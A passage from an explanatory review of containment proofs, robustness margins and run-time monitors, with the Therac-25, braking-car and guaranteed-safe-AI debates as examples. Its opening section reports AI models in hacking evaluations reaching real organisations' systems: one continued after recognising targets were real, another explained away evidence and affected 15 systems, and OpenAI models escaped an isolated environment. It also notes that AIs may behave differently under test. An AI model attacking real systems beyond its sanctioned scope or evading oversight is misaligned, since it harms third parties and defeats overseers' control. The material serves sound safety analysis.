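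### Tests without the assumed isolation

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In these tests, the models had to break into fictional targets and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments.

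The incidents involved no containment proof, but the assumption that failed, complete mediation, is one that any proof about these test environments would also have needed.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that reached real systems, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from the same test scenario, so that scenario's risk was much higher than average. In two of the three incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it had trouble reaching its fictional target. This fits the optimisation argument, since the models were searching for any route to the goal and nothing blocked the one that led outside.

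The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs but continued anyway. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then talked itself out of this, partly because the systems showed the year 2026, which it took as proof of a staged environment. When outside systems reacted to what it had done, it interpreted them as part of the simulation. Its actions affected 15 real systems.
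- An internal research model realised late in its run that its target was real, and stopped.

In Mythos 5's run, as in the Cruise crash, a false belief led to an action and then shaped how the system interpreted the results. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It also warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that weren't a controlled comparison. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company was arranging an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

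Isolating the test machines could have prevented the harm, and so could the models' tendency not to attack real systems. These two safeguards could fail together because the same misunderstanding left the machines connected and put the false statement into the models' instructions.

Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Such a check may not be enough when the isolation exists but has an unknown flaw. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This disclosure led Anthropic to start its review.

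## Margins for model error and run-time checks of the model

Nobody can check every assumption before a system starts work, and some assumptions stop being true later. Designers can therefore give the supervisor a margin, so that it stays safe even if the model is somewhat wrong, or have it test the model against the plant while the plant is running.

### Deviations and the robustness margin

A *deviation* is behaviour of the real environment that the plant model rules out. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) represents a deviation as a set d of extra transitions. A transition (q, a, q′) means that action a can take the environment from state q to state q′. If the original environment E has transitions R, the deviated environment E_d has transitions R ∪ d. The paper considers only added transitions because removing behaviour can't break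 a safety property.

A supervisor tolerates a deviation d if it still keeps E_d out of every forbidden state. It then also tolerates any smaller deviation contained in d, so a list of the largest tolerated deviations is enough to identify all of them. This list, written Δ, is the supervisor's *robustness margin*.

The list of largest tolerated deviations may have several entries, because a supervisor may tolerate two faults separately but not together. Suppose a press has an inner and an outer gate, and a hand can reach the moving parts only if both fail to close. One entry then includes the inner gate's failure and another includes the outer gate's, but no entry includes both.

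Finding Δ is hard because n possible extra transitions form 2ⁿ possible deviations. Meira-Góes and colleagues avoid checking each deviation by turning the task into a supervisory control problem. They add every possible transition to the environment and run it together with the supervisor. They then look for a second, imaginary supervisor that keeps the combined system out of forbidden states by deleting only added transitions. The added transitions that it leaves in place form a tolerated deviation.

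A fixed-point calculation finds the states in which such an imaginary supervisor can succeed. The algorithm then tries different subsets of these states to find all the largest deviations. The amount of computation can still grow exponentially, but with a shortcut that skips redundant subsets, each of the paper's examples took less than five seconds on a laptop.

### The Therac-25 and the Therac-20

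A design flaw in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, exposed patients to overdoses, several of them fatal. The accidents involved no containment proof, but Meira-Góes and colleagues show how easily a proof could have missed the flaw.

The operator chose a beam by typing "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, pressed Enter, waited for the message "beam ready" and typed "b" to fire. The X-ray beam was so concentrated that a turntable had to rotate a part called the flattener into place before the beam fired. The forbidden event in the researchers' model is an X-ray beam without the flattener, which never happens if the operator follows these steps in order. The same is true of their model of the Therac-20, an earlier machine, so ordinary verification gives the same result for both machines.

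The Therac-20 has a wider margin than the Therac-25. Both machines tolerate an operator who presses Enter or the up arrow repeatedly after choosing a beam, but only the Therac-20 tolerates one who types "e", perhaps presses Enter, goes back with the up arrow and types "x" instead. On the Therac-25, this operator can press Enter and fire before the flattener has arrived, and the patient receives the unflattened beam. The Therac-20 has hardware interlocks that hold the beam back until the flattener is in place. The designers of the Therac-25 left out these interlocks because they were expensive.

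The Therac-25 is strictly less robust than the Therac-20, which tolerates everything that the Therac-25 does and more. Comparing the two margins reveals the fault in the Therac-25's software. Meira-Góes and colleagues repaired their model of the Therac-25 by making the terminal ignore all keys after the "beam ready" message until the turntable is in position. This increases the largest deviation that the machine tolerates from 21 transitions to 26 and makes its margin equal to the Therac-20's, without any new hardware.

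The researchers already knew about the flaw, so the study doesn't show that the method would have revealed it before the accidents. The method also needed a model that included the up arrow key among its actions, so that a deviation could use this key even though the modelled operator never presses it.

They also calculated the margin of a pump that lets patients control their own pain medicine. The pump must not deliver medicine after a power failure, because it can't monitor the dose without power. It is safe if, as the model assumes, the nurse never unplugs it during treatment. It tolerates a nurse who changes the settings before starting the treatment or switches the pump off early, but no deviation in which someone unplugs it unexpectedly. The calculation identifies the assumption the proof most depends on, and a hospital can act on that information.

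Designers can also compare a system's margins for two properties. In a model of a voting machine, a voter may leave the booth without confirming the vote, and a corrupt official can then enter and change it. Meira-Góes and colleagues compared a strict rule, that the official can never select, vote for or confirm a candidate, with a weaker rule that forbids only confirming. The two margins were identical, although the weaker rule would be expected to have a larger one, because whenever the official can confirm, he can also do everything else. They suggest requiring a password to confirm, so that a single mistake by the voter no longer gives the official full control.

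### Letting a language model list the deviations

Most mathematically possible deviations could never happen in practice. For example, a machine might deliver a finished part without having received any material. Including such cases increases the computation and clutters the result. Meira-Góes and colleagues let engineers exclude them, but only if someone writes a formal constraint that rules them out.

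*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the formal models and a plain-English description of the system, and the language model lists the deviations it classifies as physically feasible. An ordinary program then checks every combination of the listed transitions and keeps the largest tolerated ones. The language model therefore affects which combinations the program checks, but not whether a combination counts as safe.

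The researchers tried this on a small manufacturing cell, the Therac-25 and a protocol for sending messages over an unreliable channel. They used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and judged by hand which of the listed transitions were feasible.

| | Manufacturing cell | Therac-25 | Message protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transitions that could be written down | 108 | 64 | 2,048 |
| Listed by GPT-5.2 | 18 | 9 | 16 |
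| Of these, feasible | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Listed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 21 | 168 |
| Of these, feasible | 14 | 8 | 60 |
| Feasible and on both lists | 13 | 5 | 5 |

With GPT's list, the program found that the manufacturing supervisor tolerates 15 of the 18 transitions. It doesn't tolerate, for example, a failed attempt to unload the buffer, which has room for a single part. The supervisor then treats the buffer as empty and lets in another part, so the buffer overflows. For the Therac-25, the program again found that pressing Enter repeatedly is harmless but choosing a beam twice is not. This is encouraging, but the Therac accidents are famous, and GPT may have reproduced the deviation from its training data instead of deriving it from the description.

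With Claude's longer lists, the program didn't finish within 24 hours for either the manufacturing cell or the protocol. It used a simple brute-force search, and a list of 26 transitions has about 67 million combinations. Shih and colleagues intend to improve the search.

The omissions matter more for safety than the infeasible transitions, which waste time, because the program never examines a feasible transition that isn't on the list. For the protocol, the two lists together contain 10 + 60 − 5 = 65 feasible transitions, so GPT missed at least 55. Nobody knows how many both models missed. Shih and colleagues plan to study how complete such lists are. Until then, the calculated margin is best understood as covering only the listed deviations.

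### What a margin costs

The margin of the braking car consists of numbers instead of transitions. Suppose the designers want it to stop in time from 20 m/s even if the road is wet, the distance sensor reads 5 m too far and the readings arrive half a second late, all at once. On a wet road that allows 3 m/s², the car needs 400/6 ≈ 66.7 m to stop. The sensor error hides another 5 m, and at a steady 20 m/s the delay hides 10 m. The supervisor therefore has to brake at a reported distance of

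66.7 + 5 + 10 ≈ 81.7 m,

more than twice the original 40 m.

This margin makes the car brake earlier even when nothing is wrong. On a dry road with perfect sensors, the car now stops 41.7 m short of the obstacle. If the sensor can't detect anything beyond 40 m, the car has to go slower all the time. The highest safe speed v satisfies v²/6 + 5 + v/2 = 40, which gives about 13.1 m/s (47 km/h) instead of 20 m/s. The measurement-robust barrier functions and the shields for delayed observation described earlier also improve safety by making the supervisor intervene sooner.

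Even this margin is too small if ice limits braking to 1 m/s² and the other two errors are present. The car then needs 200 m to stop but has only 66.7 m, so it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 1 × 66.7) ≈ 16.3 m/s.

A maximally permissive supervisor may leave no margin for model error. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) studied Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars that prescribes a safe distance to the car in front. The distance allows for the worst case in the model, where the rear car accelerates as hard as it can throughout its reaction time while the front car brakes as hard as it can. They proved in KeYmaera X that cars that follow the rules never collide, and that the distance is minimal, meaning that if the cars start even slightly closer, some behaviour allowed by the model leads to a collision. A longer distance would waste road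 space, but the minimal one leaves no margin for brakes that are weaker than the model assumes.

### What stays outside the margin

Meira-Góes and colleagues express deviations using only the model's own states and actions, so the margin can't cover harms that depend on a state variable the model lacks, such as a collision with the lorry behind the braking car. They leave deviations with extra states to future work.

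The factory press has a less obvious gap. The supervisor blocks the action *open-gate* while the press is running. If the designers use this same action to represent the worker with the bar, the analysis reports that the supervisor tolerates him, even though blocking the action in the model doesn't stop the actual worker. To represent him properly, the designers have to give the model an action that the supervisor can't block, which they can do only if they have already thought of him.

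### Checking each step against the model

A running system can also check for deviations from the model as they happen. *ModelPlex*, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2016, derives this check, called a *monitor*, from the verified model. Fulton and Platzer explain how it works in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. The proof covers a loop in which, in each round, the controller chooses an action and the plant then moves according to its equations. The monitor checks whether one round of this loop could have led from the previous measured state to the present one.

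KeYmaera X does most of the work in advance. It solves the equations of motion and reduces the question to arithmetic, with a proof that the reduction is correct. The computer on board only has to insert the measurements. For the braking car, if full braking has lasted t seconds since the last measurement, the new speed and distance must be

v⁺ = v − bt and d⁺ = d − vt + ½bt².

Suppose the car brakes from 20 m/s with 40 m to go, and the next measurement comes 0.1 s later. With b = 5, the model predicts a speed of 19.5 m/s with 38.025 m to go. On the wet road the measured speed is 19.7 m/s, which doesn't satisfy the model's equations, so the monitor raises an alarm.

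If every step since the start has satisfied the monitor, the car has followed a path that the proof covers, and it is safe. A monitor may raise false alarms, depending on how the prover simplified the formula. But after a single real failure, the guarantee no longer holds, even if every later step satisfies the monitor. The same is true of the transfer theorem.

Real measurements never match a prediction exactly, so a useful model has to allow a range. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer add an unknown disturbance to their model of a braking car, which can change the car's acceleration by any amount between two limits. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and the disturbance can reduce that by up to 2 m/s², the car has to begin braking at 66.7 m, as on the wet road. In the example, the monitor then raises an alarm only above 19.7 m/s. The same limits therefore set both the size of the margin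 and the point at which the monitor reports that the car has left it.

A *model monitor* checks a whole step, including the physics, after it has happened. A *controller monitor* checks an action before the plant carries it out, so it can prevent harm and not just report it. Strauss and Mitsch tested a controller monitor in a simulation of one car following another, in which a faulty controller let the rear car accelerate for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when braking would still have prevented a collision, and identified the condition that the controller had violated. When the researchers let the faulty controller continue, the rear car hit the front one.

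They also point out that if a simulated collision happens without any alarm, every step followed the model, so the model itself must allow collisions and nobody can have proved it safe. Simulation is therefore a quick way to find mistakes in a model that has not yet been proved safe.

### A learning agent with monitors

Fulton and Platzer use both monitors to restrict a reinforcement-learning agent. At each step, their algorithm first uses the model monitor to check whether the previous step fit the model. If it did, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. If it didn't, the agent may choose any action. They reason that the set of safe actions was derived from the model, so nothing justifies keeping to it once the model is wrong. They prove that if the model is accurate, the agent stays safe throughout its training, whichever learning method it uses. The proof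 assumes that the agent can observe the entire state.

They tested the method on a simulated cruise control that has to follow another car without hitting it or losing it. The agent could accelerate, brake or hold its speed relative to the car in front. In one set of runs, the simulation matched the model. In another, it had a 5% chance of moving the two cars 2 units closer together, which the model doesn't allow. The table gives the results from 12,848 starting positions after 100,000 training steps.

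| | Crash | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Accurate model, with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Disturbed simulation, ordinary learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |
| Disturbed simulation, with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |

The monitors prevented all the crashes when the model was accurate, as the theorem requires, and nearly all of them when it was slightly wrong. Fulton and Platzer attribute the remaining crashes to actuator faults. They also write that the restricted agent falls behind less often than the unrestricted one, but in their figures it falls behind more often. It lost the car in front in about 96% of cases, because most of the crashes had become failures to keep up. It followed steadily from more than six times as many positions as the unrestricted agent, but these were still under 4% of the total.

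In a further experiment, Fulton and Platzer rewarded the agent for returning to behaviour that fits the model whenever it had departed from the model. With a 5% chance of disturbance, the number of crashing positions fell only from 3 to 2. With a 50% chance, it fell from 41 to 34. These are small differences in one simple simulation, and they call their experiments preliminary.

### Several candidate models

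In Fulton and Platzer's later work, the algorithm starts with several models, each with its own proof and monitors. After every step, it discards the models that are inconsistent with what it observed, and it permits only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. If one of the original models is accurate, it will never be discarded, because no observation will contradict it. Every action the agent takes is therefore safe under that accurate model.

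Suppose the braking car has one model for a dry road (5 m/s²) and one for a wet road (3 m/s²). At first both are possible, so the supervisor has to brake at 66.7 m. When the driver brakes hard for another reason and the car slows at 5 m/s², the algorithm discards the wet-road model. The supervisor then no longer needs the larger margin and can wait until 40 m.

This saving depends on the road staying the same. If the car drives from a dry stretch onto a wet one, the model that fits the wet road is no longer on the list. The designers could add a model in which the braking rate may vary between 3 and 5 m/s² at any moment. But no observation on either road would eliminate that model, so the supervisor would always have to brake at 66.7 m.

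The agent can also speed up the process by choosing actions certain to eliminate at least one model, such as a short test of the brakes. Fulton and Platzer note that these experiments don't always lead to the best set of models. Designers can also supply rules that change a model and its proof together, which lets the system create models that nobody wrote in advance. The guarantee then requires only that some sequence of these rules can produce an accurate model.

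If the observations contradict every model, the list is empty. As written, the basic algorithm then permits every action, because with no models on the list, every action counts as safe under all of them. Some proofs are vacuous for the same reason. Fulton and Platzer suggest that the system could then switch to an unverified model, but only as a last resort.

### Halting on an unexpected event

When an observation doesn't fit the model, Fulton and Platzer's learning agent may take any action, whereas Gu and Zhu's kernel stops admitting actions. The difference makes sense because a software release can usually wait for a human to investigate, but a moving car needs a fallback action. That fallback can itself cause harm, as it did in the Cruise crash.

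A halt also stops only new actions, so it can't keep a one-phase rollout from finishing. It works best in plants where the supervisor can refuse the last step before any harm, as in the two-phase rollout.

ModelPlex tests the numbers in every step, while the kernel tests only whether the model allows a reported event at that point. The more events the model allows, the less often the kernel's check will raise an alarm.

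### An early, a late and an invisible deviation

Whether a run-time check helps depends on when it detects the deviation. Suppose the road is wet, and the driver brakes fully for a bend when the obstacle is still 150 m away. The car slows at 3 m/s², and a monitor based on 5 m/s² raises an alarm at once. Even if the car then returns to 20 m/s, it can still stop in time if the supervisor brakes 66.7 m from the obstacle instead of 40 m.

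Fulton and Platzer's first algorithm doesn't make this change. It tests only the latest step, so when the driver releases the brakes and the car rolls on as the model predicts, the algorithm restores the old restrictions, which use the old braking rate. Unless the agent has learned to brake earlier, the car may still hit the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. The algorithm with several models does better because it discards the dry-road model permanently. For the release agent, an early deviation might be a report that a reviewer has withdrawn an approval, when the kernel's record still shows the approval. If the agent halts before acting on that record, someone has time to correct it.

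When the pedestrian steps out 10 m in front of the car, the next reading triggers an alarm because the model doesn't allow the distance to drop that much in one step. By then it is too late to stop, whichever algorithm chooses the car's actions. The check also detects the wet road too late if the driver hasn't braked earlier. The supervisor brakes at 40 m, and only then does the check show that the brakes are weak. The supervisor can do nothing more because it is already braking as hard as possible. The brake test is useful only if it happens before the car needs its brakes.

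A half-second delay in the readings also causes a late alarm. While the car travels at a steady speed, the old readings are consistent with each other and fit the model. They start to deviate from the model only when the supervisor brakes, because for half a second they still show a car that isn't slowing down. By then the obstacle is less than 30 m away. Similarly, the kernel may receive a report that a rollout has finished although it never admitted one. The halt prevents the agent's next action, but the release is already live.

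The monitor cannot detect a constant error of 5 m in the distance sensor. It compares each reading with the one before, and because both are 5 m too large, the error cancels out and the car hits the obstacle without an alarm. Similarly, Gu and Zhu's kernel cannot detect a secret that leaves inside a permitted message, because this produces no unexpected event.

A margin can protect against this error even though a monitor can't detect it, if the supervisor always adds 5 m to the braking distance. The algorithm with several models would also keep the extra 5 m if one candidate model included the sensor error, because no observation could distinguish that candidate from the others and rule it out. Someone still has to think of the error and estimate its size, or install a second, independent sensor that makes the error detectable.

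## How much confidence a containment proof justifies

Margins and monitors reduce the risk from a wrong model but can't remove it, so a supervised system always has some probability of causing harm. A formula can separate the part of that probability that a containment proof affects from the part it doesn't.

Take one mission, such as a car journey or a single task for an AI agent, and call the model *valid* on that mission if all the transfer conditions hold from start to finish. Then

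P(harm) = P(harm | valid) × P(valid) + P(harm | invalid) × P(invalid),

where P(harm | valid) is the probability of harm on missions where the model is valid. A correct containment proof makes the first term zero, or nearly zero if we allow for a mistake in the proof itself. It has no effect on the second.

Suppose the model is invalid on one mission in 1,000, and harm follows on one in ten of those missions. The risk of harm from an invalid model is then 1 in 10,000 per mission, no matter how strong the proof is.

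The proof may still reduce risk substantially. If an unproved supervisor also causes harm on one mission in 1,000 when the model is valid, the total risk is about 11 in 10,000, and the proof cuts it to 1 in 10,000. The remaining risk comes from missions where the model is invalid, so further improvement has to come from making those missions rarer or less likely to cause harm. For example, if a margin or a better fallback action reduces the chance of harm under an invalid model from one in ten to one in 100, the risk falls to 1 in 100,000.

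Testing can put an upper limit on the total risk of harm. If 30,000 missions pass without harm, engineers can be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per mission, as long as future missions resemble past ones. They can learn about P(invalid) much sooner, because the model is invalid more often than anyone is harmed. In the example, 30,000 missions would include about 30 with an invalid model and about three with harm. But a run-time monitor's count leaves out violations it can't detect, such as a constant sensor error.

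### Very small risks and flawed arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same formula to any scientific argument that a disaster is very unlikely. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A risk report estimates only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose it puts that probability at one in a billion, and we think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one in 1,000 chance that the disaster happens. The probability that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

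A smaller figure in the report would barely change the overall estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With that figure and the same two guesses about flaws, the overall estimate would still be one in a million.

To gauge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. That figure doesn't transfer directly to machine-checked proofs. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A proof checker greatly reduces errors in the calculations but doesn't test whether the model fits the world.

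One of their examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were experts who knew the stakes and understood the underlying physics.

When a report's estimate of a risk is already close to zero, a flaw in the report is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues also explain why their argument doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, they reply, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong,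 the estimate in the example rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

P(X | not A) is usually a guess, which makes it the weak point of the calculation. If that probability were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the second term would be one in a billion, no larger than the report's own figure. A supervisor may still work when its containment proof is flawed, so designers need evidence about what happens when an assumption is false, such as tests with wet roads and faulty sensors.

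A second argument can also help if it doesn't depend on the first. The collider's safety report argued that any black holes would evaporate, then gave reasons to think the collider would be safe even if they didn't. One was the survival of dense stars that cosmic rays have struck for a very long time. Each further argument matters only if the earlier ones fail. For a supervisor, the equivalent is a second safeguard that doesn't rely on the same model.

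### A "possibly perfect" channel

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) study how much a second safeguard adds to reliability in systems with two *channels*, either of which can make the system safe. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. It had to fail on no more than one *demand* in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor has to shut down. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

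As with two sensors, engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels to get the chance that both fail. Some demands are harder than others, so a demand that causes one channel to fail is more likely to cause the other to fail, even if separate teams built them.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking how likely the simple channel, B, is to be *imperfect*, rather than how often it fails. B is imperfect if it would fail on at least one demand. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect.

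1. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection is a fact about its design and is the same on every demand. If we already know p_A, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A fails on this demand. We can therefore multiply, and the system fails with probability at most p_A × p_B.

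This settles the independence question only for someone who knows p_A and p_B. Real assessors are uncertain about both, and one discovery can change both estimates. If A fails a test, for example, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect B too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, and assume that the system certainly fails if such a fault exists. If P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates, the bound is approximately

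C + P_A × P_B.

With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², this gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If engineers improve both channels until P_A and P_B are 10⁻⁴, the product drops to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays just above 10⁻⁵ because C has not changed.

Littlewood and Povyakalo continue this work in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby summarise their method as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, however small the claimed probability is.

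A containment proof is good evidence that a supervisor is perfect in this sense, but it doesn't guarantee it, because the proof only shows that the supervisor meets its specification, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for very well-checked software, but they admit nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

Littlewood and Rushby also discuss an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer controlling the fuel pumps gave the right commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. Another device independently monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. No containment proof was involved,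 but a proof that each component met its requirements would have missed the problem, because the requirements were wrong. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check conditions that matter to the safety of the whole aircraft, such as enough fuel in every tank.

The bound may not hold for an AI agent and its supervisor, because step 3 assumes that flaws in B (the supervisor) don't affect how often A (the agent) fails. That is reasonable for a reactor's protection system, which doesn't react to gaps in its backup. But an agent that searches for any route to its goal may behave differently when a gap exists. If the agent attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000 and the supervisor has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound would be one in 100,000. If an open gap raises the rate of harmful attempts to one task in ten, the bound becomes 1/10 × 1/100, or one in 1,000.

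### Recording doubts in an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with claims about which losses to prevent and how often the owners can tolerate them, then breaks these into smaller claims about hazards and components. A containment proof can support one of the smaller claims, but other parts of the case have to justify the proof's assumptions.

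Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, describe how this could work for artificial organs. The manufacturer writes a register of assumptions at the planning stage. At release, it transfers any assumption that nobody has confirmed to the device's risk file, and while the device is in use, software monitors the assumptions that the proofs left open. For the braking car with its larger margin, part of the register might look like this:

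| Assumption | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Check in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking slows the car by at least 3 m/s² | Tests on dry and wet roads | Ice, worn tyres | Compare each braking with the model |
| The distance sensor reads at most 5 m too far | Comparison with measured distances | Dirt, low sun | A second sensor of another type |
| Nobody steps out in front of the car | Road has a fence on both sides | Gaps in the fence | None |

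The third row shows a regulator exactly where the proof offers no protection. An assumption that nobody has noticed has no row.

Malhotra and colleagues' white paper proposes a process but doesn't test whether it prevents failures, and some of them work for a company that sells verification. In one passage, they write that formal verification covers every scenario, "leaving nothing to chance". A contributor on quality assurance says more cautiously that a proof is only as meaningful as the requirements and model behind it.

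According to Littlewood and Rushby, British assessors commonly reject any claimed failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Such a *claim limit* reflects a judgement that some doubt about the requirements always remains, however strong the evidence about the components.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, warn that engineers often draw the system boundary too narrowly, so the assurance case leaves out the people and organisations around the system. They cite an analysis that used STPA to find previously unrecognised hazards of this kind in a system for monitoring prescription drugs and in face recognition for criminal justice.

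### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to apply this kind of proof to very capable AI systems. Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. It corresponds to the plant model.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, as the forbidden states do for a supervisor.
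- A *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

Advocates of containment proofs begin with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. For comparison, the advocates cite bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. That rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

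Bloomfield and Rushby agree that testing alone can't support very high confidence, but they call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative" and prefer to surround AI with layers of simpler components that limit what it can do. These layers don't fully avoid the modelling problem, because a guard for a self-driving car may itself need AI to detect other vehicles.

Martinez Suñe argues that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification may itself contain probabilities of harm. This is a reply to critics who understand the approach as a guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a bound on the probability of failure, so Martinez Suñe's reading of them is fair. But that bound is relative to the world model, so it belongs in the first term of the risk formula unless it includes the chance that the model is wrong.

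### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main dispute is about the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, treats two critiques as the most substantive: a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and an essay by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The critics' basic objection, similar to Smith's, is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a system of symbols that represents people, economies or living cells accurately enough.

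Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could verify that the risk from a given DNA sequence stays below a conservative limit. That check needs a model of how molecules cause disease. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds says that a proposal of this kind would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

A narrower guarantee is much easier to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof only has to show that the machine compares each order with the list and refuses any match. This avoids having to model the human body, but only by leaving out some hazards, since the machine would still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

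Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex.

A world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the probability of a first model error at each step, given no earlier error, is at most ε. Then a policy that is safe according to the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If an agent takes 1,000 steps a day and ε is 1 in 100,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99% for a day but only 2.6% for a year. The true probability may be much higher, since many model errors do no harm. But someone has to justify the value of ε, and it is hard to account for mistakes nobody has thought of.

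They also suggest verifying the AI for a limited time and then checking it again. This makes each proof easier, but in the example it would reduce the yearly risk only if the daily check found errors in the model.

Their second reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument has two gaps. The AI's knowledge may be in a form that neither people nor a verifier can use. An attacker also needs to predict the results of only one harmful plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every relevant effect of every permitted action.

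The third reply is that any approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough for a strong guarantee. A developer who relies on testing and several layers of defence also makes assumptions, but usually makes a weaker claim about safety.

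### Conservative models of people

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to be conservative where accurate prediction is impossible. For human behaviour, the model would include a set of things people might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier would check them all. This is the over-approximation described earlier, and it has the same difficulty of keeping the model from ruling out everything useful. If the set includes a reader responding to any message by hurting someone, the verifier could not approve any message from a chatbot.

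Critics doubt that a useful middle ground exists. One comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". Another raises the question of how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. This question is especially important because *In response to critiques* presents guaranteed safe AI as suitable for systems that may be too manipulative for people to deal with directly.

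The first of these comments also approves of run-time monitoring but finds it pointless if there really is a guarantee. The two-term formula shows why it makes sense to have both, because the proof covers harm under a valid model and the monitor checks for signs that the model has become invalid. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend monitoring and a trustworthy backup that can take over. But the critic is right that anyone who needs the monitor can't also claim an unconditional guarantee.

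### Specifications, proofs and costs

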